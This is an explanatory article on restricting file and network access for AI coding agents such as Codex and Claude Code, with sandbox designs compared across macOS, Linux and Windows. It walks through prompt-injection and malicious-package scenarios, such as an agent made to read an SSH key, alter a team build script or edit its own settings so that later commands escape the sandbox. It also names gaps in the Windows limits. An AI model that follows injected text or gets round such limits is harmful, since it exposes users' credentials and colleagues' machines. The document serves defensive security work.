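# Restricting AI coding agents' file and network access to stop compromises spreading between accounts and machines

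## What a coding agent can reach and how a compromise spreads

A coding agent is a language model and the program that runs it, which together read and edit files and run commands to do software work. Well-known examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A developer usually starts the agent in a single project's directory, called its workspace, and asks for something like a bug fix. Unless something limits them, the agent's commands can reach everything the developer can, including the team's file server, a plugged-in USB stick, a colleague's files if those are open, and other machines on the network where the developer has a login. A problem in one session can therefore affect people who never used the agent.

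A sandbox limits what a process, and everything it starts, can reach. The operating system or a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the real one) enforces the limit. Developers and vendors disagree about where to draw it. Some block only writes outside the workspace, and some block reads as well. Others give the agent its own computer, or focus mainly on the network and the passwords and keys the agent can reach. The choice depends on how the agent's commands come to run and how a compromise spreads from one account or machine to the next.

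### From model output to a running command

A language model only produces text. It can propose a shell command, but another program has to execute it, as Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam (2026) explain about OpenAI's models in *From model to agent*. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex. The agent program combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends them to the model as a prompt. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command in this directory". If it returns a tool call, the program runs the command on the developer's computer, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns a plain message, and a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before then.

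On Linux and macOS, every process runs under a user account, and any process it launches normally runs under the same account. If a developer named Alice starts the agent, then the agent, the shell it opens, the compiler and the test runner all run as Alice. The essay *Your coding agent has your keys* points out that file permissions cannot distinguish a command Alice typed from one the agent launched. Windows behaves much the same, since a new process normally receives a copy of its parent's access rights. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* tells users, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

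### Mistakes, injected instructions and malicious packages

The programmer Simon Willison quotes a warning from Anthropic's documentation that arbitrary commands can lead to data loss, system corruption and data theft. Theft requires an attacker, but an agent can cause the other two by mistake. For example, an agent asked to free disk space may delete a directory that looks like a cache but holds the only copy of a dataset.

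Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. It works because the loop adds command output to the prompt, so if the agent prints a README file, the file's contents go into the same prompt as Alice's request. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) tested four general-purpose assistants and found that all four mix trusted and untrusted data in this way, which they compare to an operating system that fails to keep its processes apart. They left out coding agents, reasoning that vendors control those more tightly, but Codex also appends command output to the prompt. Codex labels messages with roles that indicate how much weight each should carry, but nothing outside the model enforces the weighting.

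A malicious package can do harm even if the model does exactly what Alice wanted. She asks for a feature, the agent installs a library from a public registry, and the library contains hostile code. Package managers such as npm can run a package's own scripts during installation, and a test that loads the library also runs its code. The hostile code can run without the model ever reading it, so training the model to resist injected text does little here. A limit on the running process applies in all of these cases, because the operating system makes the same check regardless of why the command was run.

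### Permission prompts and sandboxes

Users easily confuse that kind of limit with a permission prompt. With a permission prompt, the agent program shows Alice a command before running it, and she approves or refuses it. Rules can replace her decision for familiar commands, and so can a second model that rates the risk, which is now the default in Claude Code's interactive sessions. A sandbox restricts the process while it runs, so any attempt to open a file or connection outside the limit fails, whatever the command turns out to do.

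When a user approves a command that runs a project's tests, they see one line, but it may run thousands of lines of code that neither they nor the model has read. Anthropic explains that in the mode where Claude Code asks first, the boundary around the project folder is only a permission prompt, so an approved shell command can still write anywhere the user's account can. An operating-system sandbox also covers the scripts and subprocesses that the command starts, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). The same post describes "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" all day stop reading what they approve.

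Automatic approval rules can fail in a different way, by misreading a command. Microsoft's editor VS Code can approve terminal commands by matching them against a list, which Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* calls a best-effort convenience, "not a security boundary". The software that splits a command into parts can miss some parts, and an obfuscated command can evade the match.

Sandboxes have gaps too. According to Bolin, the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides. Tools from MCP servers, which are add-on programs that connect an agent to other services, have to supply their own protection. Approval can also be a way out of a sandbox. OpenAI says Codex asks for approval when a task needs to cross the sandbox boundary, which leaves the decision with the same tired user. In VS Code, by contrast, approving a command does not widen what the sandbox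 allows, according to Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code*. That guide also warns against treating written instructions to the model as any kind of boundary.

### Lateral movement

Lateral movement is the spread of a compromise from the account or machine first affected to other accounts or machines. ATT&CK, the catalogue of attack methods that the American non-profit MITRE maintains, defines it more narrowly, as the techniques that adversaries use "to enter and control remote systems on a network", often by way of several systems and accounts. That definition excludes a step from one person's account to a colleague's on the same computer, because no remote system is involved, though such a step can harm the colleague just as much. ATT&CK lists nine lateral movement techniques, and the entries on shared content, removable media and remote services fit what a coding agent can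 reach.

MITRE's *Taint Shared Content* (2017) describes how an attacker can add a malicious program or script to a network drive or an internal code repository, or hide one in a valid file already there. The code runs on another system when someone opens the file from that system. MITRE lists Linux, macOS and Windows among the platforms and advises letting only a small number of people write to a shared folder.

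MITRE's *Replication Through Removable Media* (2017) describes malware that spreads on removable drives. It may start automatically through Autorun, a Windows feature that launches a program when someone inserts the drive, or it may have a harmless-looking name that leads a user to open it. MITRE lists Windows as the only platform. A USB stick moved between two Linux machines can also carry an altered script, but someone has to run it.

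MITRE's *Remote Services* (2017) describes an attacker who uses a valid account to log in to a service that accepts remote connections, and then acts as that user. Its sub-entries include SSH, the standard way to open a command line on another Unix machine, and SMB, the Windows protocol for shared folders. In organisations that manage accounts centrally, one set of credentials may give access to many machines. The attacker does not need to exploit a software flaw, because the credentials are valid.

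### Four kinds of location

On Linux and macOS, all storage appears in one directory tree. A mount is a disk, partition, removable drive or network folder attached at a point in that tree, and a command can reach it by using a longer path. Alice's Linux workstation, which she shares with her colleague Bob, has all four kinds of location at issue, as well as a build server.

| Kind of location | On Alice's workstation | Who else uses it | What Alice's account can do |
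|---|---|---|---|
| Another user's home directory | `/home/bob` | Bob | Sometimes read, almost never write |
| Remote file share | `/mnt/team`, an NFS folder with the team's build script | The whole team, from their own machines | Read and write |
| Removable drive | A USB stick under `/run/media/alice` | Whoever plugs it in next | Read and write |
| Secondary mount | `/data`, a second disk with datasets and old backups | Bob, for his datasets | Read and write |
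| (Not a mount) | The build server | The team, and a nightly job | Log in by SSH |

NFS is the usual Unix protocol for shared folders. In its common configuration, the file server accepts the user number that Alice's workstation reports, so it treats the agent's changes as hers. On Windows, a remote share can appear as a network path such as `\\server\share`, and just looking up such a path can make the computer contact another machine. Anthropic advises Windows users not to let Claude Code access certain paths of this form, because doing so may trigger network requests that bypass its permission system.

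USB sticks mostly use the FAT or exFAT format, which doesn't record who owns a file. A Linux desktop therefore assigns everything on the stick to the person who mounted it, so an agent running as that person can alter files that other people put there. Access to a second disk depends on how it is set up. Old backups are also worth checking, because a copy of a home directory contains any keys that were in the original.

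Secondary mounts also matter on Windows machines that run WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux in a virtual machine. By default, WSL2 mounts the Windows drives inside Linux, with the C: drive at `/mnt/c`. Commands that an agent runs in WSL2 can generally read and write whatever the Windows user can on those drives.

### The read route and the write route

A compromise can leave Alice's account because the agent reads something or because it writes something.

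An agent can read keys or data that give access to another account or host. Suppose a passage hidden in a library's documentation makes the agent look in `~/.ssh`, the directory where Alice keeps her private key for the build server. MITRE's *Remote Services* (2020) explains that an SSH server holds a list of the public keys that may log in as a given user. Alice's public key is on the build server's list, so anyone who can use the matching private key can log in as Alice. MITRE's *Unsecured Credentials* (2020) names `~/.ssh` as a common place to search for keys and lists Mini Shai-Hulud among the malicious programs that have taken keys from it. A passphrase makes a stolen copy of the key much less useful, but it helps less against commands run on Alice's workstation, which can often use a key she has already unlocked for the day.

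The SSH key is in Alice's own home directory, which is not one of the four kinds of location, so a rule that kept the agent out of Bob's home, the share, the stick and the second disk would leave this route open. After reading the key, the agent still has to connect to the build server or send the key to someone who will. That is why Anthropic argues for limiting network access as well as file access. Other secrets can give similar access, such as a cloud service token or a database password in a settings file on the share.

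An agent can spread a compromise by writing a file that another account or host later runs. For example, the same hidden passage could make the agent add a line to the build script on the team share. When Bob runs the script on his laptop the next morning, the added line runs with his permissions. The nightly job on the build server runs it too. The agent needs no password and opens no connection of its own, because Alice's operating system sends the change to the file server as an ordinary save. A sandbox on Alice's workstation has to block the write, because it can't control what runs on Bob's laptop, and Alice's session may be over by the time he runs the script.

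An agent can also cause harm through this path by mistake. If it changes the shared script to suit Alice's project, it may break everyone else's build, even though nobody takes over Bob's account.

A compromise can also spread through the code the agent writes in the workspace. Alice pushes that code to the team's repository, and Bob pulls it and runs it. ATT&CK counts internal repositories as shared content for this reason. Limiting file access cannot close this path, because Alice needs the agent to write code in the workspace, so someone has to check the changes.

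### What home-directory permissions already stop

Unix gives every file an owner and a group, and sets separate permissions for the owner, the group and everybody else. Only the owner can open a home directory with mode 700. Mode 750 also lets members of the directory's group look inside, but on many systems the owner is the only member. Mode 755 lets every account list the directory and read any file in it that isn't protected by its own permissions. Ubuntu gave new home directories mode 755 until 2021 and has used 750 since. Other Linux distributions vary, and upgrading the system doesn't change the mode of existing home directories.

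None of these modes lets Alice write in Bob's home directory, so the agent cannot plant a file there. With 700, or with 750 and separate groups, it cannot read anything there either. Bob's SSH key is normally safe even under 755, because the program that creates the key makes it readable only by Bob. But 755 exposes his other files, including notes, project folders, and settings files that may contain a password.

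These protections do not work if Alice has administrator rights. If she can run commands as root, the system account with full access, without typing a password, then so can the agent, and root can read and change Bob's files whatever their permissions. Without such rights, Bob's home directory is the best protected of the four kinds of location before anyone installs a sandbox. The share, the stick and the data disk are open to the agent because Alice needs to write to them, and ordinary Unix permissions cannot distinguish her from an agent running under her account.

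## Confining writes while leaving reads open

Because the agent has Alice's file permissions, a sandbox has to add its own rule. The least restrictive rule in common use is write confinement, which lets commands read almost anything Alice can read but change files only in the workspace and a few other named places, such as temporary directories. Codex works this way by default, and so does Claude Code's sandbox once a user turns it on.

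### Why leave reads open

Ordinary development work reads files from all over a computer. To build a C program, the compiler opens header files under `/usr/include` and libraries elsewhere in `/usr`. Git reads Alice's name and email address from her home directory, where package managers also keep settings and downloaded libraries. The model picks its tools as it works, so nobody can list the necessary files in advance. OpenAI engineer Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that besides the usual developer tools, Codex has to run "whatever other binaries the agent decides it needs".

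A blocked read often causes a confusing error. For example, a compiler may report that a header is missing, and the agent may try to fix a project that has nothing wrong with it. OpenAI's *Windows* describes a command that lets users open a directory to the sandbox after such a failure.

Writes are easier to predict than reads, because most builds and tests write only in the project and a temporary directory. Anthropic names `kubectl`, `terraform` and `npm` as tools that may need to write elsewhere, and lets users add those directories. Writes also do most of the direct damage. The agent needs write access outside the project to delete a dataset, alter the team's build script or plant a program that starts at Alice's next login. Reading a secret does little harm until someone else gets it, so a sandbox that also cuts off the network can let the agent read a great deal.

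A sandbox also helps only if people leave it on. According to Wiesen, before Codex had a sandbox for Windows, Windows users either approved nearly every command, including reads, or gave Codex full access. Read restrictions that keep breaking builds could push people back to that choice.

The argument for leaving reads open is stronger for some files than for others. Compilers need to read `/usr` but not `/home/bob`. When OpenAI added a Linux option that hides most of the disk, it kept a fairly short list of system locations readable, including `/usr`, `/etc` and the library directories. Alice's home directory is the hard case because it holds the settings and caches her tools need alongside her SSH key and other credentials.

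### The defaults in Codex and Claude Code

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the Codex defaults as of May 2026. Codex recommends `workspace-write` mode in folders under version control and a read-only mode in all others. In `workspace-write`, commands can write in the workspace and in temporary directories such as `/tmp`. By July 2026, OpenAI was also testing a newer system of permission profiles, and *Permissions* describes a built-in profile, `:workspace`, with much the same write rule. UT Austin course slides online in September 2026 still give `workspace-write` as the setting on a fresh install.

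Claude Code's sandbox was still off by default in October 2026. A user turns it on with the command `/sandbox` or in a settings file. The sandbox covers only shell commands, so Claude Code's own tools for reading and editing files follow Claude Code's permission rules instead.

| | Codex (May 2026) | Claude Code's shell sandbox (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| On without any setup | Yes | No |
| Commands can write in | The workspace and temporary directories, including `/tmp` | The working directory, a temporary directory for that user, and directories the user has added |
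| Commands can read | Almost everything the user can | Almost everything the user can, including credential files |
| Network for commands | Off | No hosts allowed at first; a new one needs approval |
| On Windows outside WSL2 | OpenAI's own sandbox | No sandbox |

Codex and Claude Code both let users block particular reads, and both have ways to run a command outside the sandbox. But by default, Codex confines writes, while Claude Code imposes no operating-system limits.

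### Seatbelt on macOS

Seatbelt is the sandbox framework built into macOS. Before running a command, the agent program writes a profile, a list of rules about what the process may do. It then starts the command through `sandbox-exec`, a system tool that attaches the profile to the new process. The kernel, the core of the operating system, then checks each file operation against both the profile and the ordinary permissions. Every process the command starts inherits the profile, and none can remove it.

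According to OpenAI's *codex-core*, the Seatbelt profile in Codex's default mode allows writes in the workspace and any other directories the user has made writable, except in certain protected folders inside them. If Seatbelt can't enforce the user's chosen rules, Codex refuses to run the command.

The profile is attached to the process, so applying it changes nothing on the disk. Codex can give the next command a different profile by generating different text. The rules match file paths, so they treat the internal disk the same way as a USB stick or a network folder, which macOS normally shows under `/Volumes`.

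### Bubblewrap on Linux

A Linux process can have its own mount namespace, a private view of which mounts exist and which are writable. Bubblewrap is a small program that builds such a view and starts a command inside it. It doesn't need administrator rights because it first creates a user namespace, a kernel feature that lets an ordinary user arrange mounts for their own processes without affecting anyone else's.

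Suppose Alice starts Codex in `/home/alice/app`. OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* describes how the sandbox builds up its view of the disk:

1. Bubblewrap attaches the computer's whole directory tree, starting at `/`, as read-only.
2. It attaches `/home/alice/app` again at the same path, this time writable, and does the same for the temporary directories.
3. It attaches the protected folders inside the workspace, such as `.git`, once more as read-only.
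4. It gives the command its own process namespace and, when the network is off, a network namespace with no outside connection.

If the command now tries to change `/mnt/team/build.sh`, the kernel returns an error saying that the file system is read-only. Alice's permission to edit the script makes no difference, because the view of the mount is read-only regardless of the file's permissions. The rule also doesn't depend on how a disk stores permissions, so the NFS share, the FAT-formatted USB stick and the second disk all become read-only in the same way.

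When rules overlap, the one for the more specific path applies. A user can therefore make a project writable, hide one folder in it, and open a single folder inside the hidden one. The sandbox also stops commands from creating protected folders that don't exist yet. If the project has no `.codex` folder, for example, Codex attaches an empty device at that path.

Some computers don't allow ordinary users to create user namespaces, partly because attackers have used them to reach bugs in the kernel. Ubuntu has restricted them by default since version 24.04. Anthropic tells users to add a security profile that exempts only Bubblewrap, whereas OpenAI's *Sandbox* suggests a command that lifts the restriction for every program on the machine. Anthropic's approach is safer on a shared computer.

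### Landlock and seccomp

Linux's Landlock feature lets a process restrict its own access without special privileges. The process gives the kernel a list of directories and the operations to allow in each. The kernel refuses those operations anywhere the list doesn't allow them, both for that process and for everything it starts. Unlike Bubblewrap, Landlock doesn't change how the filesystem appears to the process, and it needs no user namespace. To confine writes, the list would allow reading anywhere under `/` and writing only in the workspace and temporary directories.

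Codex used Landlock before it moved to Bubblewrap, and keeps it as a fallback. Landlock rules can only grant access, so if one rule lets a process write to the workspace, another rule in the same list can't block writes to `.git`. As OpenAI explained at the time, an older version of the Linux sandbox first made such folders read-only through a mount namespace, then applied the Landlock rules. Codex now uses the fallback only for policies simple enough for it to enforce exactly.

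Seccomp filters system calls, the requests a process makes to the kernel to do things such as open a file or create a network socket. A filter can refuse a whole class of calls, but it can examine only numeric values. When a program opens a file, the filter receives the memory address of the file name and cannot safely use it to look up the name. Seccomp therefore cannot enforce rules for particular directories. Codex uses it to block network calls and relies on the mounts or Landlock to restrict file access.

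Codex also sets a kernel flag that stops a command from gaining rights its parent didn't have, so `sudo` no longer works, even on a workstation where Alice can normally use it without a password. This closes one of the gaps that ordinary file permissions leave, since a process with full root rights could undo the mounts.

### Sandlock and the cost of starting a sandbox

An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, so even a small delay at the start of each one adds up. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a Linux sandbox for this kind of use, built from Landlock and seccomp. It needs no administrator rights, container image or mount namespace.

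Sandlock divides decisions according to when it has the information to make them. The user can say before a command starts which directories it may write to, so Landlock enforces that rule in the kernel. Other decisions, such as whether a connection goes to an approved address, have to wait until the command is running. For these, seccomp pauses the system call and passes it to a supervisor process outside the sandbox. The supervisor copies the address, checks the copy, and makes the connection itself, so a program can't present a harmless address for the check and then swap in another. Sandlock refuses any operation that none of its parts can check safely.

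Sandlock can also redirect a command's file changes to a separate layer, and the user can apply or discard them after the command ends. This would help against mistakes inside the workspace, where ordinary write confinement offers no protection. If the agent deleted half of Alice's project, the deletion would exist only in the layer until she accepted it.

Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock on a six-core Linux machine with 8 GB of memory and found that it added a median of about 5 milliseconds to a trivial command over 20 runs. Docker, the most widely used container system, took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to run the same command. Over 500 commands, Sandlock would add roughly two and a half seconds and Docker about two minutes. Redis, a database server, handled about 75,200 write requests a second under Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference within the normal variation between runs.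 Under Docker, Redis ran at about 76% of its unsandboxed speed.

When the supervisor had to handle every network message, a short exchange between two sandboxed programs took 55 microseconds instead of 20. The added delay hardly matters beside a call to a language model, which takes at least a tenth of a second. The Redis test used only the fixed rules, though, and Wang and Zheng give no timings for large builds with the held-back writes turned on. In that mode the supervisor intercepts file operations, and a build can perform many thousands of them.

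Wang and Zheng also ran ten simple tests of the limits, such as trying to read outside the allowed directories, and the limits held in all ten. No one was trying to break out in these tests. Wang and Zheng say Sandlock can't handle kernel flaws, and they recommend a small virtual machine for running hostile code from many customers.

Sandlock denies both reads and writes unless the user allows them, yet Wang and Zheng found that Python, `make`, Node.js and the test runner `pytest` all ran unmodified once the tools had access to their temporary directories. This suggests that restricting reads doesn't have to break the most common tools, though they leave a systematic study of others to future work.

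### Files in the workspace that stay read-only

The workspace contains files that other programs run or take settings from, and those programs are often outside the sandbox. The clearest example is a Git hook, a script in `.git/hooks` that Git runs automatically at certain moments, such as just before a commit. If a sandboxed command could add a hook, the hook would run with all of Alice's usual access the next time she committed her work. Git's configuration file can also name programs for Git to run.

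The agent's own settings raise a similar problem. Anthropic explains that a command that can edit them could grant itself permissions, or add a hook or MCP server that Claude Code would start outside the sandbox. The first command would stay within its limits but allow a later one to escape them.

Codex makes the workspace's `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders read-only. If `.git` is a file that points to a Git directory elsewhere, Codex protects that directory too. OpenAI tests the macOS version by running sandboxed commands and checking that they fail to write a Git hook or a Codex settings file.

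Claude Code protects a longer list of individual files. The list includes most of the agent's settings, shell startup files such as `.bashrc`, the settings folders of two popular code editors, and the hooks and configuration inside `.git`. It also covers files that would make the workspace look like a Git repository's internal directory, since Git might then read its configuration from there. The only way to exempt any of these files is to turn off file isolation altogether.

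A Git commit writes to `.git`, so under Codex's default rule it needs approval to run outside the sandbox. Claude Code leaves the rest of `.git` writable, so the agent can commit without asking. Codex's rule is simpler to check, while Claude Code's works only if Anthropic has thought of every file that matters.

Write restrictions can't cover everything in a project that somebody might later run, because the agent still has to be able to edit Makefiles, tests and package scripts. If a developer then runs `make` in their own terminal, code the agent has put in those files can run outside the sandbox. OpenAI therefore warns users to treat writes to scripts, build steps, package manager hooks and shared directories as sensitive.

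### How OpenAI built a Windows sandbox

Windows has nothing that fits this job as neatly as Seatbelt or Bubblewrap. Wiesen describes three built-in features that OpenAI considered and rejected.

AppContainer, which Windows uses to isolate apps, sets a firm boundary around a program whose access needs are known in advance. Nobody could list those needs for Codex, because it runs whatever tools the task requires. Windows Sandbox isolates programs well by running them in a temporary virtual machine with a clean desktop. But Codex has to work on Alice's real project with her own tools, and Windows Home editions don't include Windows Sandbox.

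The remaining candidate was integrity levels, which Windows uses to rank processes and files by trustworthiness. A low-integrity process can't write to a higher-level file, so OpenAI could have run Codex at the low level and lowered the workspace's level to match. That would have opened the workspace to writes from every other low-integrity process on the computer, which Wiesen judged too broad.

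#### The two checks on a write

OpenAI instead built its first version from ordinary Windows permissions. Windows identifies each user and group by a security identifier (SID), and a file's access control list determines which SIDs may read or change it. Software can also create a SID that belongs to no real user. OpenAI created one called `sandbox-write` and used access control lists to give it write access to the workspace but explicitly deny it write access to `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents`.

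Codex then ran each command with a write-restricted token. A token is the record attached to a process that identifies the user it runs as. With a write-restricted token, Windows allows a write only if the user has permission in the normal way and at least one SID on a second list attached to the token has permission too. The second list contained `sandbox-write`, Everyone (the Windows group that includes all normal accounts), and the SID of the current login session. Reads required only the user's normal permission.

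| Where a command tries to write | Does Alice have permission? | Does a SID on the second list? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code in the workspace | Yes | Yes, `sandbox-write` | Allowed |
| Alice's Documents folder | Yes | No | Refused |
| `.git\hooks` in the workspace | Yes | No, an entry denies it | Refused |
| A folder that Everyone can change | Yes | Yes, Everyone | Allowed |

This version needed no administrator rights, which had been one of OpenAI's aims. But the limits depend on entries stored with the files. Adding these entries to a large workspace can be slow, and changing the rules later means editing them, whereas on macOS Codex only has to generate a new profile.

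#### Why the firewall required separate accounts

The first version restricted network access poorly. It set environment variables that sent web traffic to a dead address, and it placed dummy versions of programs such as `ssh` ahead of the real ones in the search path. Many tools follow such settings, but any program can ignore them and open a connection directly. Wiesen calls the protection "advisory" and says OpenAI did not design it to withstand hostile code.

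Windows Firewall can block connections properly, but it couldn't single out the sandboxed commands because it can't match a rule to a SID on a token's second list. A rule for Alice's account would also have blocked her browser, a rule for `python.exe` would have applied to every Python program she ran, and blocking a port would have affected the whole computer.

OpenAI therefore gave the sandbox its own Windows accounts. Setup creates `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`, and a firewall rule blocks outbound connections from the first only. An administrator has to approve this step once, so OpenAI calls this version the elevated sandbox and the earlier one the unelevated sandbox. Setup encrypts the new accounts' passwords and stores them where neither account can read them.

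On Windows, Codex, running as Alice, could not reliably start a process with a restricted token for a different user. So Codex now starts a small helper program as the sandbox account, and the helper creates the restricted token and runs the command. Every write by the command must still pass both checks, but the first now applies to the sandbox account instead of to Alice.

As of May 2026, OpenAI recommended the elevated version and kept the unelevated one for computers whose administrators don't allow the setup. The design may change again, since Codex began accepting another Windows sandbox, `mxc`, around August 2026, according to a list of code changes compiled by Navigara.

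#### Giving the new accounts read access

Windows doesn't normally let one ordinary user read another's profile, the folder under `C:\Users` that holds a person's documents and settings. OpenAI's sandbox account is a separate user, so at first it couldn't read Alice's profile. This unintended block would have made many simple commands fail.

Wiesen says OpenAI wanted the sandbox to be able to read whatever the real user could. Setup therefore gives the sandbox accounts permission to read that user's profile and common system folders such as `C:\Program Files`. It does this in the background because changing permissions on so many files takes time. Wiesen describes the list of folders as best-effort.

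On 26 February 2026, OpenAI made an exception for SSH keys and stopped giving the sandbox accounts access to Alice's `.ssh` folder and a few others. Its stated reason was that OpenSSH, the standard SSH program, warns if another user can read a private key. The elevated sandbox should therefore be unable to read her key, but the unelevated sandbox still reads files as Alice and can open it.

The read access may also have extended to other people's files. The technology site Gadget Hacks reports that the accounts in the March 2026 release could read `C:\Users` and everything beneath it, and that it could not confirm any later narrowing. Wiesen mentions only the real user's profile. If Gadget Hacks is right, installing the sandbox on a Windows computer that Alice shares with Bob would have let her agent read Bob's files, which Windows had previously kept private.

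### Where the Windows limits run out

The two checks can't protect a folder that Everyone has permission to change, because the Everyone entry satisfies both. OpenAI's *Sandboxing*, an early page about the Windows version, described this as that version's main limitation and said that commands could create, change or delete files in such folders. Codex looks for these folders and suggests that the user remove the permission. That may not be possible, because people often open a folder to Everyone so that several users of one computer can share it. In such a folder, the agent could change a script that Bob later runs.

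FAT and exFAT drives have no access control lists. The same problem affects Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, which also uses restricted tokens to confine some of its processes on Windows. *A new approach to browser security* (Chromium Blog, 2008) noted that some USB sticks used a format without the necessary permissions. Chromium's *Sandbox* says that malicious code inside its sandbox can read and write files on FAT and FAT32 volumes if it can work out their paths.

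Codex's Windows sandbox relies on the same kind of check, so it should have the same gap. Chromium doesn't mention exFAT, but exFAT drives also lack access control lists. A user can't fix this by removing the Everyone group's permission, because the drive can't store the change. Alice could unplug the stick while the agent works, or reformat it with NTFS, the standard Windows format, which does store permissions. On Linux and macOS, the sandbox protects the stick without either step.

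OpenAI's published account of the design doesn't cover team shares mapped to a drive letter, such as `Z:`. Windows keeps these mappings separate for each login session. The elevated sandbox logs in as another user, so Alice's `Z:` should not exist in the sandbox's session.

A sandboxed command could still try the share's full network path, `\\server\share`. It would connect using a local account from Alice's computer that has no login on the file server, so the server would normally refuse it unless the share accepts guests. The firewall rule may add little here, because Windows itself opens the connection to a file server on a program's behalf. OpenAI allows such paths in Codex's file rules, but a rule on Alice's computer can't give the sandbox account a login on the server.

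The unelevated sandbox runs inside Alice's own session, so her `Z:` drive should be visible and readable. Writes are harder to predict because the file server applies its own permissions and has no record of a SID that OpenAI made up on Alice's computer. The first Windows version denied full network paths outright, according to OpenAI's *Windows Sandbox Status*, but that document predates the current design. A team that depends on the unelevated mode could test this by having the agent try to create a harmless file on the share.

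Developers can avoid most of these questions by running either agent in WSL2, where the Linux sandbox makes the Windows drives under `/mnt/c` read-only along with everything else. But programs in WSL2 can also start Windows programs, which run outside the sandbox. Anthropic says that blocking this in Claude Code requires an optional seccomp filter, which users may have to install separately.

### What remains open on Alice's workstation

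Alice's own machine runs Linux. If she starts either agent in `/home/alice/app` with write confinement on, the confinement changes what commands can do at each location as follows.

| Location | Before | With write confinement |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's home directory | Sometimes read, almost never write | Sometimes read, never write |
| The team share | Read and write | Read |
| The USB stick | Read and write | Read |
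| The second disk, `/data` | Read and write | Read |
| The build server | Log in by SSH | No connection while the network is off, but the key is readable |

Confining writes protects the team share most and adds little protection for Bob's home directory. An injected instruction can no longer make a command add a line to the build script that Bob and the nightly job both run. A careless command can't delete the only copy of a dataset on `/data`, and nothing the agent runs can leave an altered file on the USB stick.

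These results depend on where Alice starts the agent. If she starts it in `/mnt/team`, the share becomes the workspace and the build script is writable again. The script also becomes writable if she adds the share as an extra writable directory for a task. Such additions are common. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* shows that the company's own configuration makes all of `~/development` writable. This reduces the number of approvals needed when a task covers several projects, but it also lets an agent working on one project change the code of all the others.

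Codex's default also lets the agent write to `/tmp`, which every user of a Linux computer can normally use, so an agent could leave a file there for Bob to open. It couldn't replace a file Bob had put there, since Linux normally stops users from deleting or renaming each other's files in that directory. Claude Code's sandbox uses a separate temporary directory for each user.

An agent whose writes are confined can still read Alice's SSH key, a database password in a settings file on the share, the old backups on `/data` and, where permissions allow, Bob's files.

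With the network off, a hostile command can't send any of this out directly, but it could copy a password into a source file and wait for Alice to push the code to a repository that others can read. Anything a command prints also leaves Alice's computer, because it goes to the model on the vendor's servers as part of the next prompt. That doesn't give the data to an attacker.

Many tasks, such as installing packages, need the network. The UT Austin slides tell students to turn on network access in Codex and note that installs fail without it. According to OpenAI, commands then have unrestricted outbound access unless the user also lists permitted hosts. A malicious package that runs during an install could read Alice's SSH key and use it to log in to the build server without writing any files outside the workspace.

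## Blocking reads of other accounts, shares and drives

A read block stops the agent's commands from opening user files outside the workspace, so a malicious package could not read an SSH key there and use it. The block can also cover Bob's files, the team share, the USB stick and the second disk, but only if the rules include their mount points.

### Why block reads as well as writes

Confining an agent's writes still lets it read Alice's SSH key, the database password on the share and the old backups on `/data`, any of which could give an attacker access to another machine.

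If Alice blocks reads of her whole home directory and every mounted volume, then allows reads of the project, she also protects the secrets she has forgotten about. Blocking individual files would protect only those she remembers to name, because Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files, according to Anthropic. She would probably name `~/.ssh` but forget the copy in her backups.

A read block also limits what attacker-written text can reach the model. Suppose Bob's agent follows an injected instruction and leaves a file on the team share that repeats it. Alice's agent would pick up the instruction by reading the file, and write confinement wouldn't prevent that.

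Leaving reads open poses little danger while a session is offline. But installing packages requires network access, which is less dangerous to turn on when reads are blocked. For most tasks, the block barely inconveniences Alice. Fixing a bug requires the project, its libraries and the usual tools, but hardly ever Bob's home directory or a USB stick. If a task needs one outside file, she can copy it into the workspace.

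### Claude Code's read block

Claude Code has a single setting, `permissions.blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`, that blocks reads outside the folder where the session started and any folders the user has added. It is off by default and requires version 2.1.257 or later, according to Anthropic's *Settings reference*. In auto mode, Claude Code asks before the first read outside these folders, and one of the answers turns the block on.

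The sandbox covers shell commands but not Claude Code's built-in file tools, so the block treats the two differently. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* tells staff that the most common mistake is assuming the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads.

#### File tools

When the block is on, the tools that read, search and navigate files reject any path outside the working directories. This applies in every permission mode, including `bypassPermissions`, which otherwise skips nearly all prompts. Claude Code can still read its own supporting files, such as the user's saved instructions and plugins. Allow rules can't override the block, so a user who wants Claude Code to read another folder has to add it as a working directory.

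#### Shell commands in the sandbox

If the sandbox is also on, it denies commands read access to the user's home directory and to `/Users`, `/home`, `/root`, `/Volumes`, `/mnt`, `/media`, `/run/media` and `/srv`. It then restores read access to the working directories, the session's temporary directory and the parts of `~/.claude` that commands need.

Git also needs a few files from the home directory, so Claude Code allows reads of the user's global Git settings again but keeps Git's stored passwords blocked. People sometimes put an access token in the settings file itself, and Anthropic advises them to block that file with a separate `denyRead` rule.

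On Alice's workstation, these rules cover Bob's home directory, the team share and the USB stick, but not the second disk, `/data`. A Python script running in the sandbox could therefore still open the old backups. The file tools would block access to those files because they check each path against the working directories rather than the list. Any disk mounted in an unusual place, such as `/scratch`, also needs its own rule, which its owner has to add.

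#### Shell commands without the sandbox

Without the sandbox, the block is much weaker for shell commands. Claude Code prompts the user before running a command that it recognises as reading a file outside the working directories. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that this prompt appears even in auto mode and `bypassPermissions` mode. Claude Code also prompts the user when a command is too complicated for it to trace.

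But a command such as `npm test` doesn't mention any outside file, and the code it runs can open anything Alice can. Claude Code has no sandbox on Windows outside WSL2, so these prompts are its only check on shell commands there.

#### Who can lift the block

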